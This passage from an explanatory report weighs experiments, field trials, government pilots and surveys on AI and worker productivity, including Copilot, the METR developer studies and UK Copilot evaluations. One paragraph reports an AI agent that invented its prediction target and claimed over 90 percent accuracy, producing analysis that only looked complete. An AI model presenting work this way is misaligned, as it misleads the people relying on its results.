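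In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran an experiment similar in design to Noy and Zhang's, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and 13 different models. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving funded the experiment, which was preregistered with the American Economic Association. Participants earned a fixed sum for each acceptable task. Access to AI raised their earnings per minute by 81 percent, before bonuses, and their grades by 0.6 points out of 7. Participants took about 8 percent less time for each year later that their model was released (p ≈ 0.04).

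These experiments report speed in different ways, so the table converts each result to both measures. The last column assumes that people could keep doing the same task all day at the same quality.

| Experiment | People compared | Tool | Less time per task | More tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 67% |
| Peng and colleagues | 70 who finished | Copilot, 2022 | 56% | 126% |
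| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, shoe tasks | 385 | GPT-4 | 25% | 34% |
| Merali | Over 500 | 13 models | About 45% | 81% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | GPT-4o | 8%, not significant | 9%, not significant |

Merali also found that people using better models did not produce better work. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone earned grades of 5 to 6, but people using them averaged about 4.3, about the same as people using weak models. Participants improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. On tasks that required other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain in speed was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, participants had only a chatbot with limited tools, so this result is little evidence about agents that can operate the spreadsheet themselves.

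In an October 2026 experiment, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, participants had 30 minutes to complete a data-science task from a real job application with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one failure, the agent invented the outcome it was supposed to predict, using the same data it then predicted from, so it reported a meaningless accuracy of 90 percent or more. The analysis looked complete, and it took someone who understood the data to see the problem. A researcher who had only timed how quickly people finished would have counted it as a success.

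## Field experiments and staggered rollouts at work

The question in most policy documents is what happens when an employer gives its own staff an AI tool for their regular work. Two kinds of study come close to answering it. In a field experiment, researchers or managers randomly choose who gets the tool. In a staggered rollout, some workers get it before others. Some employers randomize the order, as the company in the materials-science paper supposedly did, and others decide it themselves.

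In both, people may ignore the tool, share it, change jobs or ask for it early.

### Ten things to check in a workplace study

Suppose the manager of the city office now tests the drafting tool on the clerks' ordinary work for several months. Anyone who wants to rely on the result should find out:

- whether the manager drew lots for individual clerks, whole teams or single letters;
- whether the estimate is the effect of access or the effect of use;
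- how much statistical power the trial had, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a realistic size;
- whether there were spillovers, such as clerks with the tool drafting letters for colleagues without it;
- how many clerks dropped out, and whether more left one group than the other;
- whether the outcome is output (residents' problems solved) or activity (letters sent);
- whether anyone measured the quality of the letters;
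- whether the researchers registered their plan before they had the data;
- whether outsiders can get the data;
- what part the employer and the tool's seller played.

These aims can conflict. Randomly assigning whole teams helps keep the tool from spreading to the comparison group, but a trial with 20 teams has far less statistical power than one with 200 individually assigned clerks. Randomizing each letter gives the most comparisons, but clerks may then hold back the letters they least want to write without the tool.

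### Three experiments with GitHub Copilot

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments with GitHub Copilot, the tool tested in the toy-server trial. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each randomly chose which of their developers got Copilot first. The companies ran the experiments to help decide how widely to adopt it, and later shared their records.

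| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Dates | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | Jul to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Lots drawn for | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Teams' starting dates |
| Effect of use on pull requests | 27.4% | 17.9% | 54.0% |
| Standard error | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |

A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Among the 4,867 developers left after exclusions, those who used Copilot completed 26.08 percent more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

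Microsoft's experiment was the most precise, so it carries about 64 percent of the weight in the pooled figure. Microsoft was also the only company where the effect was statistically significant on its own. Developers there had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27 percent gain means roughly one extra pull request a month.

Microsoft emailed the chosen developers about Copilot, but only 8.5 percent had signed up after two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5 percent. By then AI coding tools were becoming well known and developers in the control group wanted Copilot too, so Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April. As a result, the two groups' use of Copilot differed substantially for only a couple of the eight months. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage people to use Copilot, and take-up there passed 60 percent. At the manufacturer,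 some teams got Copilot only six weeks before others.

The effect of access was much smaller than the effect of use. Before the control groups got Copilot, developers with access at Microsoft and Accenture completed 4.66 percent more pull requests than those without, with a standard error of 3.56. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 percent, so offering Copilot may have made no difference. Cui and colleagues warn managers not to forecast from the low early take-up, and that is fair now that so many developers use these tools. But the abstract gives only the 26 percent effect of use, which a reader could easily mistake for what a company gained by buying Copilot.

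Cui and colleagues arrived at 26 percent by giving more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most between the groups, including some weeks after the control groups had access. This is a sensible way to handle noisy data. Without those weights, and using only the early period at Microsoft and Accenture, the effect of use was 20.16 percent with a standard error of 14.37, which is not statistically significant. The researchers entered the study in a public trial registry as *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024) on 7 October 2024, about ten months after the last experiment ended. They openly call it "post-registered", but readers can't tell from the entry whether the researchers chose the weights before seeing the results.

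Accenture also ran a separate, possibly earlier, experiment and abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42 percent of the participants. Nobody had recorded who used Copilot, so Cui and colleagues had to guess. Based on that guess, they estimated that pull requests fell by 39 percent, with a standard error of 37. Including this experiment lowers the pooled estimate of the effect of using Copilot from 26 to 21 percent.

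The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers approving a pull request rose by about 10 percent. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a program that can run) that succeeded fell by about 17 percent, with a standard error of 7.

Cui and colleagues note that their estimate is much smaller than the one from the toy-server trial. They suggest that Copilot suits some coding tasks better than others and that coding is only part of a developer's job. They give the toy-server figure as 58 percent, but the original paper, which shares two authors with theirs, reported 55.8 percent.

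### Turning an effect of access into an effect of use

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 1,000 of its 2,000 developers, chosen at random. Those offered it complete 3 percent more tasks than the others, with a standard error of 1.5. Of the 1,000, 600 use it, and nobody in the control group does. Dividing by take-up, as with the clerks, gives:

effect of use = 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percent

standard error = 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5

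The estimate is still two standard errors from zero. Dividing by take-up makes the effect bigger without making the evidence any stronger.

If 10 percent of the control group had used the assistant anyway, the effect of using it would be 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the offer made no difference to the 400 who ignored the assistant, but spillovers can make that assumption false. If those 400 completed 1 percent fewer tasks because they had to review the extra code their colleagues were producing, the users' true gain would be (3 + 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or about 5.7 percent. Dividing 3 by 0.6 would understate that gain and hide the drop in the other 400's output.

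The 5 percent gain applies only to people who used the assistant because the company offered it. The 400 who ignored it may have known it wouldn't help with their work, so a ministry can't assume the same gain from making everyone use it. For an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everybody, 3 percent is the better guide, provided that take-up stays the same.

At Microsoft in the early period, the effect of access was 3.91 percent and the effect of use was 22.19 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives an average take-up of about 18 percent over the weeks of the experiment, although 44 percent of the developers had signed up by the end. Nearly all of the 22.19 percent figure therefore depends on a minority of the people offered the tool, most of whom started late.

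### Customer support, with and without lots

The customer-support study that Lagarde and Handwerker cited is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025. It covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on product management. The agents answered technical questions from business customers, and their employer gave some of them a GPT-based assistant before others. Cui and colleagues cite a 14 percent gain in productivity, which the study measured as problems resolved per hour. The most experienced agents gained little.

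Because the employer did not choose the early groups at random, comparing them with the late groups assumes that both would have changed in the same way over time without the tool. If managers began with teams that were already improving, the tool's estimated effect includes that improvement. The estimate could be too low if they began with teams that were struggling.

Cui and colleagues analysed the same developers with and without using random assignment, which gives a rough idea of how much it can matter. When they compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not, regardless of assignment, the estimated gain at Microsoft was 7.6 percent, compared with 27.4 percent in the randomised analysis. At Accenture it was 52.7 percent, compared with 17.9. The non-randomised estimates had much smaller standard errors, so they would have looked more convincing. Chance could explain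 part of these differences, and developers choosing for themselves is not the same as a manager choosing for them. But the non-randomised estimate was lower at Microsoft and higher at Accenture, so a reader can't simply adjust every non-randomised result downward.

The Congressional Research Service briefing introduced both studies in one sentence, as cases where some workers got a tool before others "so that researchers could compare" them. That description would apply whether a lottery or a manager decided who got the tool first.

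Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomized trial in customer support. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents on its Taobao shopping site. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore. Agents with access used it in 29 percent of their chats on an average day, and 18 percent of these agents never used it.

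Access to AI cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Using it cut them by 27.6 and 4.1 percent. Someone writing a speech could quote any of the four figures as the time AI saves. The average chat lasted 466 seconds, so 1.1 percent is about five seconds. Agents also handled two or three chats at once, so a shorter chat does not lead directly to more customers served per hour.

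Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating slightly, by 0.042 points out of 5. It didn't change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. A company's conclusion about whether the assistant improved the service would therefore have depended on which of the two it measured.

The averages also don't show that the top-rated agents did worse on some measures. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. The weaker agents improved, but customers gave the top fifth lower ratings than before and returned to them more often with unsolved problems. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, which may have broken their concentration. Everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, so even the top fifth were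 fairly new to it.

This is one of the better trials on several of the ten points. It was large, and the agents worked independently and mostly from home, which left little room for spillovers. Ni and colleagues also checked the assumption behind dividing by take-up, and found no significant effect among agents who had access but never used the assistant. But four weeks is too short to tell whether the top agents adjusted.

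### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment that Planet Money and Lagarde used measured revenue and profit, which are much closer to what economists mean by output than chats or pull requests are. For the five-month experiment, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to get either a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp or a standard business guide.

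The experiment did not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. The difference between strong and weak businesses has received far more attention, although the average effect is what shows whether AI advice made the group as a whole more productive. Small firms' profits swing widely from month to month, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but it was large enough to rule out gains as big as those in some other studies.

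The estimates for strong and weak performers changed between versions of the paper. Planet Money reported that strong performers gained just over 20 percent and weak performers lost roughly 10 percent. A Harvard working-paper version puts the gain at just over 15 percent and the loss at about 8 percent. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports that low performers lost nearly 10 percent and high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The gap between the two groups, at more than 0.20 standard deviations, is the better-supported finding.

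The published version also corrects Planet Money's explanation that low performers had asked about harder problems. Otis and colleagues found that the owners differed in which advice they acted on, and that neither their questions nor the AI's answers accounted for the gap. To avoid the same result, an employer would need to help people judge advice, and training them to write better questions might achieve little.

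### Experienced developers who took longer

The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The typical project had more than a million lines of code.

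Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected time savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

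The 19 percent is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers used AI on about 84 percent of the tasks where it was permitted. The unadjusted gap was 34 percent, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 19 percent. The developers timed themselves, although the researchers could check many of the times against the recordings.

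Becker and colleagues randomized individual tasks, which let them compare each developer with themselves and detect an effect with only 16 people. But 246 tasks from 16 people provide less information than 246 people would, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects so well that it could add little, the projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

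Becker and colleagues wrote that, despite their result, AI tools could still be useful in many realistic settings, and that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot. They also thought better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that these ten took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup had grown.

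The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Among those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

An experiment can badly underestimate the time AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a quarter of their tasks and saves nothing on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 12.5 percent. If the developer keeps that quarter out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

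Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR thought the estimates were probably too low. The developers it lost were the most enthusiastic AI users, whom forecasters of AI's effects would most like to know about.

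The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. One of its 16 developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended work that was hard to describe neatly. The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to the tasks developers chose to submit, and the effect on all their work may have been less negative.

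METR has published the data from both experiments, so others can try different assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6 percent and estimates speedups of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the developers and tasks. Its author deliberately chose values that favour large speedups and offered none of the figures as a best guess.

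METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or experiments with assigned tasks. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person worked with AI on every task or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

### How people repeated the slowdown

A 19 percent slowdown was easy to summarise and contradicted what nearly everyone expected. In *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), the blogger at Birchtree asked whether readers remembered it and answered, "Of course you do, it was all over the place!" The blogger had only just discovered METR's February update.

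Some people were still reporting the original result as news a year later. On 24 July 2026, the Chinese news portal Sina carried *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), whose headline says that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent. The figure is slightly off, since taking 19 percent longer means finishing about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour. A bigger problem is that METR had said five months earlier that developers were probably faster with AI by then. The developer who wrote about taking part in the first experiment had warned that it would be a mistake to still cite it three months later.

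The update was also misread, in the opposite direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed posts claiming that METR's new research showed an 18 percent productivity boost. That number comes from the ten returning developers, and the experiment's organisers had said they did not trust the result. Readers who compared the two headlines could conclude that AI had gone from slowing developers down by 19 percent to speeding them up by 18, a 37-point swing that METR never claimed to have measured.

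None of this calls for a retraction. As far as anyone has shown, Becker and colleagues reported their experiment accurately and described its limits. The result has since gone out of date, and journals and preprint servers have no notice for that. Writers can still cite it accurately by including the date and setting, for example by writing that in early 2025, experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took longer when they could use AI.

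### What METR reports about current models

METR's newer measurements show how much the tools have changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's estimates of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the original estimates, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. At the original pace, time horizons would have grown about 32-fold in the 20 months since March 2025, when the first developer trial was under way.

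The lengths of METR's time horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tried. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because METR has only rough estimates of how long people need for some tasks.

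A time horizon measures what a model can do alone, whereas the developer trials measured people working with a model, so it would be a mistake to turn a time horizon into a productivity gain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. The developers in the first trial knew their projects better than almost anyone, so many of them would have needed much less time.

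Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The 19 percent slowdown is therefore very weak evidence of how today's models affect developers, but METR has not produced a reliable number to replace it. The positive results are just as old. The Copilot experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, the Kenyan one had finished by early 2024, and Alibaba's ended in February 2024. A briefing written now should use neither 26 percent as the gain from current coding agents nor 19 percent as the loss.

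### Activity, output and quality

The studies also counted very different things, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

| Study | Who got the tool | What researchers counted | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Lots, by developer or team | Pull requests a week | 4.7% more, not significant |
| Ni and colleagues | Lots, by agent | Length of a chat | 1.1% shorter |
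| Otis and colleagues | Lots, by business owner | Revenue and profit | No average effect detected |
| Becker and colleagues | Lots, by task | Time to finish a task | 19% longer |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Employer's choice | Problems resolved per hour | 14% more |

Pull requests are a convenient measure because software records them automatically, but they vary widely in size. One developer at Microsoft had 892 in a week, almost certainly not all of them substantial. Developers there had none in nearly two-thirds of their weeks. Cui and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values and argue that each company's habits keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. That may have been true of code completion in 2023, but an agent that splits its work into many small pieces could raise the count without getting more done.

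In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take when they could use AI, but they also took longer to finish. A researcher who measured output by counting lines of code would have reported a large gain from the same work.

In the invented trial, the clerks' letters could pile up on a supervisor's desk. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something similar in software. They studied 718 companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times, using 300 million records of code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of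 the changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises the result as developers writing much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

The companies chose when to adopt the tools, so the rollout was staggered but not randomized. Firms that adopted early may have been growing faster or managing their developers differently. But the study covers agents as well as older assistants, and it tracks the work beyond the person using the tool, which the Copilot experiments could do only in part. For a growth forecast, that may matter more than random assignment, because an experiment can accurately measure how much faster people write code without showing whether their employer sells more software.

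### Who ran the studies and who can check them

Researchers who study people at work usually need an employer's help, and the employer often has an interest in the result. Two of the six researchers on the Copilot paper worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and that he and his colleagues analysed the data. In the study by Ni and colleagues, Alibaba built the assistant, ran the trial, and employed two of the six authors.

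This does not make the results wrong. Both papers report findings that their companies might have preferred to leave out, such as the top agents' worse service at Alibaba and the failed builds at Accenture, one of Microsoft's partners in the study. The greater risk is publication bias, since a company that finds no benefit from its product has little reason to give the records to economists. Registering a trial before it starts would at least leave a record of it if the results were never published.

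Other arrangements give researchers more freedom. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, could review their manuscript only to check for confidential information. Universities and charitable funds, among others, paid for the Kenyan experiment, and its data files are available with the published paper.

Companies' control over data matters most where AI is changing work fastest. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that the assessment put the possible acceleration at a factor of two. METR discloses in a note at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. METR could still publish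 its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but a government economist who wanted to use the factor of two would have to take most of the evidence on trust.

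## Pilots, surveys and company figures

Field experiments can take years to be published, but a government can run a pilot, survey the participants and announce the result within months. On 2 June 2025, five months after one such trial ended, a minister told the House of Commons in a written statement that this "landmark government AI experiment" had used a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

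From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot, which programmers use. The headline finding of the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Microsoft promoted this as nearly two weeks per person and "a significant productivity boost" if extended across the public workforce.

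### How a survey produced 26 minutes

This figure is based on users' estimates, not timed work. Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users to choose a band for how much time Copilot saved them each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each band with its midpoint, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 replies. They did not survey anyone without Copilot, so this was not an experiment like the trials in the previous two sections.

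The choice of midpoints matters more than it might seem. The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the 12 bodies, asked its own users a similar question. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), 30 percent saved more than an hour a day, 33 percent saved 30 to 60 minutes, 27 percent saved less than 30 minutes, and the rest reported no saving. With midpoints, and 60 minutes for the top band:

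0.30 × 60 + 0.33 × 45 + 0.27 × 15 ≈ 37 minutes a day

With the lowest value in each band instead, the same answers average 28 minutes.

The cross-government survey also had no option for people who lost time. Someone who spent ten minutes a day fixing Copilot's drafts could only tick the lowest band, and the midpoint method would presumably count them as saving two and a half minutes. Counting the top band as 60 minutes could instead understate the savings, because some people may have saved much more.

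Only about 36 percent of licence holders replied, and they were probably the keener ones. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used Copilot, whereas around 20 percent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to Microsoft's usage records. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average saving would have been about 9 minutes instead of 26. That assumption is too harsh, but it shows how much the average depends on the people who didn't reply.

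Those who replied had to compare their real working day with an imagined one without Copilot. People are bad at this, as METR found when developers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Respondents may also overstate the benefits of a tool they like, and 82 percent of the users surveyed did not want to go back to working without Copilot. A comparison group would help if researchers measured what both groups got done. The survey did not cover time spent checking Copilot's work, although the Government Digital Service concluded that people had to oversee that work at all times.

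Other problems could have made the estimate too low. Some staff received their licences only at the end of October, many were away over Christmas, and most were still learning to use the tool. People more familiar with AI reported larger savings, which the Government Digital Service took as a reason to invest in training and support. That may be right, but enthusiasts may also overstate their savings.

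Even if the 26-minute figure were exactly right, it would be about 6 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day and would raise productivity only if people did something useful with the time. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent it.

### What the Department for Business and Trade did differently

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers 1,000 licences over the same three months. The department gave about 70 percent of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November, it asked licence holders to record in a diary each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

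The diarists also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would normally have done the task. If the answer to either was no, the analysts counted all the time spent on the task as a loss. Suppose someone spends half an hour making an image with Copilot, estimates that it would otherwise have taken two hours, and then does not use it. The department would count a loss of half an hour, whereas an ordinary survey would record a saving of an hour and a half.

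This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours a task to 0.6, and the saving on presentations from 0.8 hours to nothing. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The adjustment may be too severe for new tasks, some of which were presumably worth doing.

The department did not publish a daily figure, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of diary entries, then dividing by 300 diarists and five working days, gives about 55 minutes a day before the adjustments and 25 after them. The adjusted figure is almost the same as the cross-government one. Users reported similar results in the two evaluations, although the evaluations are often contrasted. They differ mainly in what officials concluded from those reports.

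Volunteers wrote 82 percent of the diaries. Roughly 35 percent of volunteers took part, compared with about 18 percent of the people chosen at random. The department decided not to correct for this because the two groups were equally satisfied with Copilot. But it does not list any test of whether volunteers reported larger time savings, which readers need to know to interpret the time figures.

To check the diaries, researchers watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

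| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot saved time on data analysis according to the diaries, but people observed using it were slower and less accurate. With only 11 participants, one unusually good or bad spreadsheet user could account for that result. The slides took less time with Copilot but were far less accurate.

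The department wrote that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", but explained that this was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, but the department had consulted only six of them. Some users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. In its headline, Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) shortened the department's conclusion to "no productivity improvement", which reported a question the department had barely examined as a negative result.

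### A comparison group that was not random

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed Copilot users and a comparison group of staff without licences, receiving 1,716 and 2,535 replies respectively. It adjusted for differences between the groups, such as grade, job, age and enthusiasm for AI. Its analysts, who fixed their plan before collecting the data, estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks".

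The 19 minutes seems to be the average saving for each of the eight tasks rather than the total for the day, so it probably doesn't show that the true saving is slightly below the earlier figure of 26 minutes. The estimated savings on just two of the tasks, 26 minutes for searching and 25 for emails, add up to 51 minutes. Eight tasks at 19 minutes each would add up to more than two and a half hours, which is hard to believe when only 30 percent of users said they saved over an hour.

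Differences between the groups may explain part of this. Staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through their managers or colleagues, and nobody had recorded how long either group's work took before the trial. The evaluation acknowledges both problems. It also covers only headquarters office staff, since Jobcentre staff did not get Copilot. A minister could cite it as evidence that headquarters staff who wanted Copilot reported saving time with it, but that is a weaker claim than a saving of either 19 or 26 minutes.

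### "Measuring up"

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, published a briefing on claims of this kind, *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*. The institute's researchers Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies examined existing studies instead of producing their own estimate. They warn that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and to reshape the jobs of thousands of civil servants (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

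*Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's associate directors, sets out the main findings. Studies measure time or money saved but seldom check whether services improve, and they rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology. Positive figures get the headlines, AI companies influence what researchers study, and few people go back after a pilot to see whether the benefits lasted. Parker also criticises surveys that ask people how much time they saved "without even offering an option for tasks taking longer". She does not name a survey, but her description fits the one that produced the 26-minute figure.

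The briefing also criticises studies that use a language model to judge which tasks language models can do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* points out that the AI is then judging its own abilities. Markson also reports a concern that new civil service tools automate existing methods of estimating productivity and so could repeat their flaws on a larger scale.

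The institute recommends that researchers report ranges, measure service quality and errors as well as time, combine several methods, and explain how far a result depends on its setting. It illustrates the importance of setting with its own research, in which social workers thought AI transcription could give them more time for the people they help, but some managers implied that they might use the time saved to increase caseloads. Parker argues that larger caseloads could still count as a productivity gain, or could reduce productivity if overworked staff left.

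These recommendations are sensible, and the Department for Business and Trade had already followed some of them. But a finance ministry cannot work out from a list of weaknesses how far wrong an estimate is. Ministers would need trials for that. The long-term studies the institute calls for would also mean waiting while the tools change.

On 26 May 2026, two weeks after the briefing came out, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a parliamentary question about AI and public-sector efficiency. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026) records that she cited potential gains of up to £45 billion a year. The question had not mentioned the briefing. Her figure comes from a separate review of digital government, not the Copilot trials, and £36 billion of it depends on simplifying and automating services. She gave the top of a range without the bottom, a practice the institute wants officials to stop.

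### Did 95 percent of companies get nothing from AI?

Pessimistic numbers can be just as weak. In July 2025, MIT's NANDA project published *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, its main claim was that 95 percent of organisations saw no measurable effect on profit and loss from generative AI. The researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

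None of these is a random sample of companies. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organisations, it means about three of them. Even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 16 percent. Conference attendees and the projects that companies choose to announce could also be more or less successful than the rest.

The definition of success is also demanding. In the invented trial, the clerks saved 20 minutes a day, but the city would see no effect in its accounts unless it cut paid hours or avoided hiring someone. A company in the same position would count among the 95 percent, as would one that had never tried to measure the effect or whose project was only a few months old. "No measurable return" can therefore mean that the tool was useless, that it helped in ways the accounts do not record, or that its effect is unknown.

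The claim changed as it spread. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune on 18 August, reported that about 5 percent of AI pilot programmes achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" while the great majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. That figure is for pilots rather than organisations, and a company may run several pilots. Rapid revenue growth is also a much stricter standard than a measurable return, and most office software would not meet it. Estrada also describes the sample differently, as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Headlines described the projects without a measured effect as failing.

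A cautious writer could cite the report as evidence that many companies had not turned AI projects into visible profits by mid-2025, but should not use the 95 percent figure in any calculation.

### Nine in ten executives

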